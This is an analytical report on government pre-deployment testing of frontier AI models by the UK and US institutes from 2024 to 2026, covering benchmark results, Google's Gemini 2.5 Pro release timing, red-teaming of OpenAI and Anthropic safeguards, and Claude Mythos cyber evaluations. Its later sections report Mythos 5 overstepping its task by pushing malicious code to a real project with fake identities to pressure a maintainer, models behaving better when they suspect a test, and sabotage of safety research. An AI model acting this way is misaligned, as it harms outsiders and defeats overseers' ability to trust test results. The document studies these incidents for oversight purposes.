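The institutes again had a "limited period" of access, this time to an early version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. That may be why they didn't test safeguards, since they would have learned little about the version customers would use. The early version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they made more changes and ran the tests again.

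| Test | Institute | Size | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (Cybench) | American | 40 tasks | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | British | Part of a set of 47 | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | British | 13 tasks | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (MLAgentBench) | American | 9 tasks | 48% | 49% |
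| Software engineering | British | Part of a custom set | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | British | Part of a custom set | 57% | 58% |

o1's apprentice-level score is uncertain. The technical report's opening summary gives 46%, but its detailed results give 36%, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. No whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%, so the total of 13 may also be wrong.

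Cybench was the only test in the table on which o1 clearly did better than the reference models. o1 solved every challenge that any of them had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute by reading records of the attempts and judging how realistic the tasks were. A private evaluator would have struggled to get such help, which supports the British government's original argument for a state tester.

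In biology, o1 did worse than human experts on four of the five LAB-Bench subjects and about as well on reading tables. When the American institute asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts. When the institute removed the answer choices from 200 of the sequence questions, scores mostly fell, which suggests that models had been getting some questions right by elimination. But many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 when the correct answer was 379, so the stricter marking may have understated its ability. AISI again kept its biology results private.

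The poor result in software engineering is harder to interpret. In one group of tasks, the model's tools were sometimes deliberately faulty, and o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 72% for the upgraded Sonnet. The gap could reflect a real weakness in o1 or the early version's own trouble with tools. The institutes accepted that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher on many of the tests. AISI also wrote that it lacked the time to assess "the ceiling of capabilities for o1", which is what a government most needs to know before a dangerous model is released.

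The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet for both reports, and the results show how uncertain such scores are. At apprentice-level hacking it scored 36% in November and 46% in December, on a slightly different number of tasks. Its score on MLAgentBench fell from 57% to 49% after the American institute changed the limits on each attempt. The testers' choices could therefore change a score by about as much as the gap between two rival models. I would trust the reports on large differences, such as a safeguard that fails most of the time, but much less on which model was slightly ahead.

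The scores are now mainly of historical interest. In late 2024, both models failed every task that required apprentice-level skill or more in planning and carrying out cyberattacks. The New York Times reported that by spring 2026, models were completing whole network attacks in AISI's tests.

### What happened to the results

Both institutes gave their initial findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before the models came out, but did not decide whether either company should release its model. Each report includes a disclaimer against reading the results as showing whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release".

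Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet even though both institutes had found ways round its safeguards. The release was defensible at the time. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems. The model was not much better than its rivals at anything dangerous, and Anthropic's own tests had found no signs of catastrophic risk. The case for delay would have been stronger if a much more capable model had had the same safeguards.

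There is no documented case of either company changing its model because of the joint tests. The two reports don't describe any changes. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions the joint test in one sentence of its introduction, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions its test but states that the results are "not included in this report". The released o1 had safeguards that the tested version lacked, but OpenAI had already planned to add them.

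Companies can report such changes when they want to. When Anthropic launched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, it wrote that it had used advice from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to update its filters and train its models further. It credited AISI with testing the model, but not with any particular improvement. Both companies may have quietly fixed problems the institutes had found. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI often didn't disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property.

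Customers could use the upgraded Sonnet for four weeks, and o1 for 13 days, before the institutes published anything about them. The tests were mainly for the developers, then for the two governments, and the public got a partial account later. That account still included much more than AISI had published about the previous winter's tests, when it didn't name the model.

### Sixteen models in the first year

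In November 2024 AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, announced that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year. In *Our First Year*, they named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI on testing their most advanced models, and wrote that AISI also regularly tested models that were already public.

The figure of 16 doesn't show how well the Bletchley arrangement was working, because Ilott and Leung didn't say how many of the models AISI had tested before release. They also didn't list the models, or say how long AISI had each one or how many others it had requested but not received. A quick run of automated questions on a public chatbot might count the same as several weeks with an unreleased model.

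TIME reported that at least three models were tested before launch, naming Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. This doesn't perfectly match the tally, since o1 came out about three weeks after Ilott and Leung gave their figure. AISI might have finished testing o1 by then, or TIME may have combined a November total with a December launch. Hersey didn't identify the OpenAI model among the 16. TIME also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet only once, although AISI tested both versions before their release.

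The number tested after release is also uncertain. If the tally includes the five public models that the AI Security Institute wrote about under colour names in May, at most 11 of the 16 were tested before release. The tally may also include reference models such as GPT-4o, which would lower that maximum further.

### The international network

At Bletchley, governments had planned to develop shared testing methods, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes took up that work. Ilott and Leung counted ten bodies like AISI in the network, which first met in November 2024. In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights were already public. According to NIST, they tested it on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages, and their technical staff met every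 week to compare their work. The mathematics and reading questions were probably already too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run the same test in three places. The exercise helped them develop shared methods, but they couldn't learn from it how to share an unreleased model.

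## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "before release"

Nobody disputed the release dates of o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the British and American institutes tested them. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages over 12 weeks in 2025, and AISI received it some time after the public did. Whether AISI could still have tested it "before release" depends on which stage counts as the release.

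### Twelve weeks of previews

On 25 March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to paying users of its Gemini app and to users of AI Studio, its website for trying out models. In the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the model Google's most intelligent. Within days all users of the app had access to it, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025). TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

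The announcement covered the model's scores in mathematics, science and coding but no safety tests, and Google didn't publish a model card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a card because the release was "experimental". As TIME later recounted, she said Google had already run safety tests. She added that Google would use a limited rollout to collect feedback and improve the model, then publish the card at the production launch.

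Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists several kinds of test and attributes the release decision to an internal council. It gives no results on weapons or hacking and does not mention outside testers.

A 17-page version of the card followed on 28 April, and Google updated it again on 9 May. By then, the card showed that the March model had reached an internal alert threshold for hacking. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm, which the March model had not reached. The model had solved 4 of 12 hacking challenges designed for experienced professionals.

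Google put out further previews labelled 6 May and 5 June. On 17 June it declared the model "generally available", meaning stable enough for businesses to build on. In *Gemini 2.5*, a post for software developers, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) noted that there were "no changes from the 06-05 preview". In *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, Doshi (2025) named Snap and SmartBear among the businesses already using the latest versions in their products.

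### Whether Google had finished its own tests

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, suggested that the April model card was thin either because Google hadn't finished its safety tests or because it had decided to hold back the results until the full launch (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google's documents don't settle this. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had done "pre-release testing" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson mentioned tests during development and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the model's team, but not the tests for dangerous capabilities. The April card listed those among the tests "held prior to release".

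The May card no longer has the words "prior to release". In it, Google explained that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may therefore have launched Gemini 2.5 partly because of Gemini 2.0's results, and finished the dangerous-capability tests later. As Google predicted, Gemini 2.5 did not reach a dangerous level, although it did cross the alert threshold for hacking.

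### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British lawmakers. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. Only 14 of them sit in the House of Commons, and the rest sit in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Their complaint was mainly about disclosure. Google had launched the model without a safety report, had then published a minimal one, and hadn't told journalists whether AISI was involved. They asked Google to:

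- accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models
- state for each model which government agencies and other outsiders were testing it, and exactly when

The letter relied on pledges from the Seoul summit of May 2024, not on the testing statement from Bletchley Park. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, initially listed 16 companies, including Google. The companies promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, and said they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to be publicly transparent about this work, except for sensitive information, and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part.

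In a background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI called Google's silence about governments an explicit violation, but said the late safety report violated only the "spirit" of the pledge on risk assessment.

The charge that Google stayed silent is stronger. Fortune had asked in April whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, and Google hadn't answered. An explanation that arrives five months after launch is of little use to somebody deciding in April whether to rely on the model. Google could still argue that the pledge has no deadline and that a general account of its outside testing would satisfy it.

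The charge about the late report is more doubtful, because Google never promised in Seoul to publish by launch day. Some people who follow AI policy defended the company on this ground and pointed out that Meta and xAI disclosed less. Others replied that most people would understand a promise to report on a model as a promise to do so by the time they could use it. If Google wanted a couple of extra months, it should have said so when it made the pledge. Google told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

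Fortune's reporters also cited a promise Google made at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new "public releases". Calling the model "experimental" does less to excuse Google under that promise, since the company had plainly released it to the public.

### What Google told TIME

TIME revealed in its article on the letter that Google had given AISI the model late. The letter did not make this accusation, probably because the signatories didn't know.

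A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments. The spokesperson said that AISI and other outside testers were among those who put Google's models through "rigorous safety checks", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Because the spokesperson described these checks as part of the "development process", readers could naturally have assumed that AISI had tested the model before launch.

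Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. TIME paraphrased this part of the answer, so Google's exact words about the timing are not public. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune that day, quoted the same statement and reported that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, but didn't mention that the public had got the model first.

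This was a step back for Google, which in early 2024 had been the first company known to give AISI an unreleased model. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as private testers. Neither article reports an answer about the American institute, although under the Seoul text the United States is Google's home government because the company is headquartered there.

### Whether a public preview is a deployment

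The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deployment", and the testing statement doesn't make the meaning clear either. Doshi used the word "experimental" to explain a missing document, but Google has not publicly argued that a preview doesn't count as deployment for the purposes of outside testing. It would need an argument like that to claim that AISI had a chance to test the model before deployment.

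This view has some merit. A developer that opens a model to a limited group can find faults that appear only in use and fix them before many more people depend on the model. Because Gemini runs on Google's servers, the company could also have changed or withdrawn the preview at any time. If every small trial counted as a deployment, developers would have less reason to hold trials.

However, Google's preview was widely available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, that the model was marked experimental but that this was "a rather widespread release". The label concerned usage limits and stability, and someone with a free account could still ask the model for help breaking into a network. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared the company to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

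Google's staff also described 25 March as a release. Kavukcuoglu called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release", and the spokesperson who told Fortune about "pre-release testing" meant testing before that date. Google would be inconsistent if it took credit for testing the model before its release in March but treated June as the release when asked about AISI.

The critics are right about this case. If people whom the developer hasn't selected can use a model, the developer has deployed it, whatever it calls the release. A trial with a few dozen chosen customers under contract would be harder to classify, and it would help if the companies and AISI agreed on a rule for such trials.

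### Testing between the preview and the final version

Google's case is stronger if general availability on 17 June counts as the real deployment, because outside groups tested the model before that date.

According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), these groups had the 6 May preview "for a number of weeks". Google paid them and told them to develop their own methods. In one exercise, specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers and used the model to plan a mission, which the testers graded for feasibility. They found the model's answers accurate in places but too general to enable an attack. Another group found that the model was about as capable as other models of scheming against its users.

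The best argument for Google's approach is that a long preview gives testers several weeks with a model, whereas they often get only a few days before a launch. This would be a very good way to test a model if the preview were closed to the public.

But Google states in its technical report that the outside groups did not test the final version. In Google's own tests, the May preview solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges, and the version in the final report solved 6. Google allowed more attempts at each challenge in the later run, so the model may not have improved that much. The outside testers also had only black-box access through AI Studio and could turn down the safety filters only as far as other AI Studio users could, so they had roughly the same access as the public.

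The technical report describes the outside groups as including "civil society and commercial organizations" and doesn't mention a government. So its account of their timing can't be used to date AISI's test.

| Date treated as deployment | AISI's test | Tests by the private groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March (experimental version) | After deployment | Probably after, since they focused on the 6 May version |
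| 17 June (general availability) | Unknown, because Google said only that it shared the model after 25 March | At least partly before, but not on the final version |

The testing statement called for external tests "before and after" deployment, so at least two rounds were needed. A single test in May would cover only one of them, whether deployment began in March or in June. Google fell short of the standard it had endorsed at Bletchley Park unless an outsider tested the model before 25 March, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

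It is harder to show that the late access broke the Seoul pledge the lawmakers relied on. Google had assessed the model internally before March, and the pledge calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Britain was not Google's home government under the pledge, so AISI's part in any evaluation was even more optional. The Bletchley statement is clearer on this point, although it is older and looser.

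The delay probably did little harm, since Google and the outside groups found no capability they judged severely dangerous. But AISI could not have known that in advance, and by the end of April the public had been using the model for weeks.

### No duty to give the date

In late March the newsletter Transformer complained that, without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety tests. The later cards settled this but left the question about AISI open. The public learned the order of events only in August, after journalists had asked repeatedly and 60 lawmakers had signed a letter.

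Google had no obligation to disclose it sooner. The Seoul pledge to explain "how" governments take part doesn't cover when they receive a model, and the testing statement doesn't mention publishing dates. AISI had no obligation to disclose it either, and it normally keeps its dealings with developers confidential. It could see that people might misunderstand Google's statement, but it didn't have to correct them.

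The public account is still compatible with very different tests. AISI had almost 12 weeks before general availability if Google gave it the model on 26 March, but one week if Google did so on 10 June. Google could even have waited until July without making its August statement false. Outsiders would need only the date of AISI's access to know which of these happened.

AISI doesn't appear to have published its own account of the timing. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced a wider research partnership with the institute, under which it would share models, data and ideas. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". They didn't say whether AISI would get the next model before the public did.

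## Tests with deeper access in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards while OpenAI was still building them. AISI's testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI repaired the weak points, and the testers tried again. In earlier tests, AISI had received a nearly finished model, run its tests and reported back. Anthropic had a similar arrangement with AISI and CAISI. Both companies published accounts of the work on 12 September 2025, and these are the best public evidence that government testing has made AI products harder to misuse.

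### OpenAI's safeguards

AISI was trying to find out whether people could get help with biological misuse from GPT-5 or from ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
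- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- special set-ups with some protections switched off, so that testers could attack one part at a time

OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The access OpenAI gave covers most of what AISI had asked developers for in October 2024, although OpenAI doesn't mention fine-tuning. The monitors' reasoning was probably the most useful addition, because a tester whose attack is caught can read what triggered the monitor instead of guessing what to change.

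AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its filters further. OpenAI doesn't claim to have fixed everything. The two teams met about once a week from May until after the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so OpenAI could act on findings before each launch.

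According to OpenAI, AISI found that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. There are no before-and-after figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved. The improvement also may not have carried over to other subjects, since in spring 2026 AISI's testers still got hacking tips from a newer ChatGPT model within hours.

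CAISI instead tested whether an attacker could hijack ChatGPT Agent while a customer was using it. CAISI had early access to learn how the product was built, and attacked the released version in July. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, but then it found a way past those protections. The complete attack worked about half the time, and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

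That is the only repair OpenAI gives a time for. A company that runs its product on its own servers can evidently fix some flaws very quickly once someone has found them. But CAISI seems to have found these flaws in a product people were already using, which supports the testing statement's call for tests both before and after deployment.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's work with the two institutes centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after the models were deployed.

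The testers received versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger protections. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to success even if the classifiers still blocked it. Anthropic gave them documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

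The testers found several kinds of weakness, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic patched one kind directly. It restructured its safeguards in response to another attack, because blocking that attack alone would have left similar ones open. It improved its filters in response to others, and was still using the most recent finding to make improvements when it published its account. Anthropic gives neither a total nor the time each repair took, so nobody can compare its record with OpenAI's.

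Both accounts come from companies that had an interest in looking responsible and could choose what to include, but the governments supported them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* recommended both posts and confirmed that AISI had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST referred to "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work with AISI. This is considerably more evidence of results than there was from the joint tests of late 2024.

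The testers had advantages that criminals lack, so a criminal would have found fewer of these weaknesses or taken longer to find them. Giving testers such advantages seems a good way to test safeguards, because a few government staff have only a few months to anticipate what a very large number of users might try over years.

Deep access to safeguards did not guarantee enough time for other tests, as AISI's short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year showed.

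### What the agreements promise

OpenAI calls its arrangements with the two institutes "voluntary agreements", and AISI also describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so either company could stop. The clearest link between a written agreement and testing before release is in Anthropic's account. Anthropic says the institutes evaluated its classifiers "as part of our respective agreements" and "prior to deployment". But it is describing past tests, and it doesn't promise to provide its next model.

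Google DeepMind's December 2025 research memorandum with AISI came with a similarly general description of testing the company's most capable models. In May 2026 AISI also partnered with Microsoft. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the partnership covers tests of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. This at least gave Microsoft a public relationship with AISI, when there had previously been little evidence that it had promised access at all.

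None of these descriptions includes a minimum number of days or a list of the models a company will submit. The American memoranda of August 2024 were firmer in referring to "major new models" before their public release. So the companies gave AISI much more in 2025 than the Bletchley text called for, but took on little more obligation to keep doing so.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published results within six days. The public couldn't use the model, so people had no way to check AISI's results for themselves.

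AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

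Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still making progress near the limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher one. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer network, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

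AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no human defenders and lacked many of the defensive tools a real company might have. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

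About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done that before.

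The government used the findings mainly to advise organisations. AISI told them to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep full logs. It directed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the two bodies published joint advice on how defenders could use AI. AISI also decided to build simulations with active defences, because undefended ones would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

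There is no public sign that the results changed Anthropic's plans for the model, which it had already decided to restrict by the time AISI published. The findings were still useful to the government because it no longer had to rely on Anthropic's own description of the model.

### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, a UK AISI testing exercise went wrong. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. It gave the models open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it can do as a trusted tester.

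Anthropic's Mythos 5, deployed in June, accounted for 43 of the runs. In nine of them it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats that figure. AISI counted 17 such actions by Mythos 5 and two more in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by the permitted means and turned to a real, unrelated open-source project. The model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

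AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions barred agents from the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with such instructions. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the errors don't fully explain what it did. AISI also had no one watching the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July because of unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They contained it within about an hour.

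AISI had left the internet open to the models, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI's deeper access to the models made the accident possible. A helpful-only model with no filters and real tools gives the best measure of what an attacker could do, but is also the most dangerous version to leave unattended. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these exercises and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

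AISI published all this a week after it found the problem, which is hard to fault. But the incident weakens one argument for state testers, that governments can be trusted to handle unreleased models more carefully than private firms. Anthropic responded mildly, calling for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely and saying it looked forward to working with AISI on its inquiry, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

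### What Mythos 5 did when AISI repeated the test

AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the incident on 23 October. A natural explanation was that Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, since it had called its targets "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting the task just before the model submitted the malicious code, working from the model's summary of its work. This time, a simulator with no internet connection produced the responses to the model's actions.

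The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

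An honest mistake is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. It often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the project containing a settings file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use these assistants. The researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

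They then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

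Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5 had described the model's behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 was more than seven times as likely as Opus 4.8 to try to deliver the code. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in about three quarters of its runs and might have gone further with more memory. Still, Anthropic's tests seem to have missed a serious problem that AISI found only after deployment.

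A low score is not always reassuring either. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome.

### Why later models behaved better

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in both studies. In Anthropic's reproductions of the incident, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, while newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test, as XenoSpectrum reports.

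AISI has good reason for doubt. Mythos 5 mentioned that its behavior might be under test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get an excellent score but could still be dangerous in use.

Test awareness alone could explain the drop from 60% to 0.3% only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in more than 99% of runs. This assumes that it is just as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but never does so when it suspects a test. Such frequent suspicion is possible, because a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning, but it is a strong assumption. The newer models also wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because of practical obstacles. This difference points towards better training, unless the newer models were writing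 what they thought a tester wanted.

Other results suggest that the improvement is incomplete, whatever its cause. When AISI started Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 partway through the original attack, both often continued it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a different Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Training probably helped, but the near-zero scores are not a reliable estimate of how often these models would misbehave in real work.

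In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had actively continued sabotage of AI safety research in 7% of cases in one test, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. It warned against reading too much into these figures because models were increasingly aware of being tested. The same month, AISI put an open-source agent in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

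More realistic tests would help, but they can't reproduce everything that happens in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, as staff used the model under monitoring. The Mythos 5 incident supports the institute's argument that tests before deployment remain necessary but that control should depend mainly on gradual release and continued monitoring.

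### What AISI still cannot see or demand

Even with its deepest access, AISI doesn't learn how developers train their models. It had the full written reasoning of every model in its October study, but Järviniemi and colleagues could only hypothesise that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning. They would need Anthropic's training records to check this. AISI also can't settle the disagreement about the later models, because it doesn't know what Anthropic changed between versions.

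Much of the work also remains unpublished. AISI has published detailed results for only some of the 30 or more models it had tested by December 2025, and the dozen or so vulnerability reports it gave OpenAI are not public. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks, but AISI could publish how many weaknesses it found in each company's safeguards and how many the company fixed, without describing any of them.

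The incident also showed how much AISI depends on developers' consent. Anthropic and AISI had to agree that a few researchers at each could read the complete records, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. They also agreed to share the records with METR for an independent review. According to eWeek, Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls on others. That was a sensible precaution, but a developer could pause tests for worse reasons, and AISI would have no power to stop it. By September 2026, Anthropic had withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI's pre-release tests.

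## The White House request to withhold models from Britain in 2026

Until 2026, developers decided whether AISI saw a model before its release. That summer, the American government began to take over part of the decision. It first intervened in access for the companies' customers, and by September it was also intervening in access for Britain's testers.

### Washington's growing control over access

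In May 2026 American officials reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government's older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The United States then had arrangements with five large developers, and was better placed than in 2023 to take on the role the testing statement gave to home governments.

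In June President Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" through which developers would share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out making this a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. But the same month the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew both models. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

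About two weeks after the export order, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Gold reported in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, so it probably felt more pressure to agree than the word "asked" suggests. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

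The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The cyber director's office later refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework has a rule about foreign testers.

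### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

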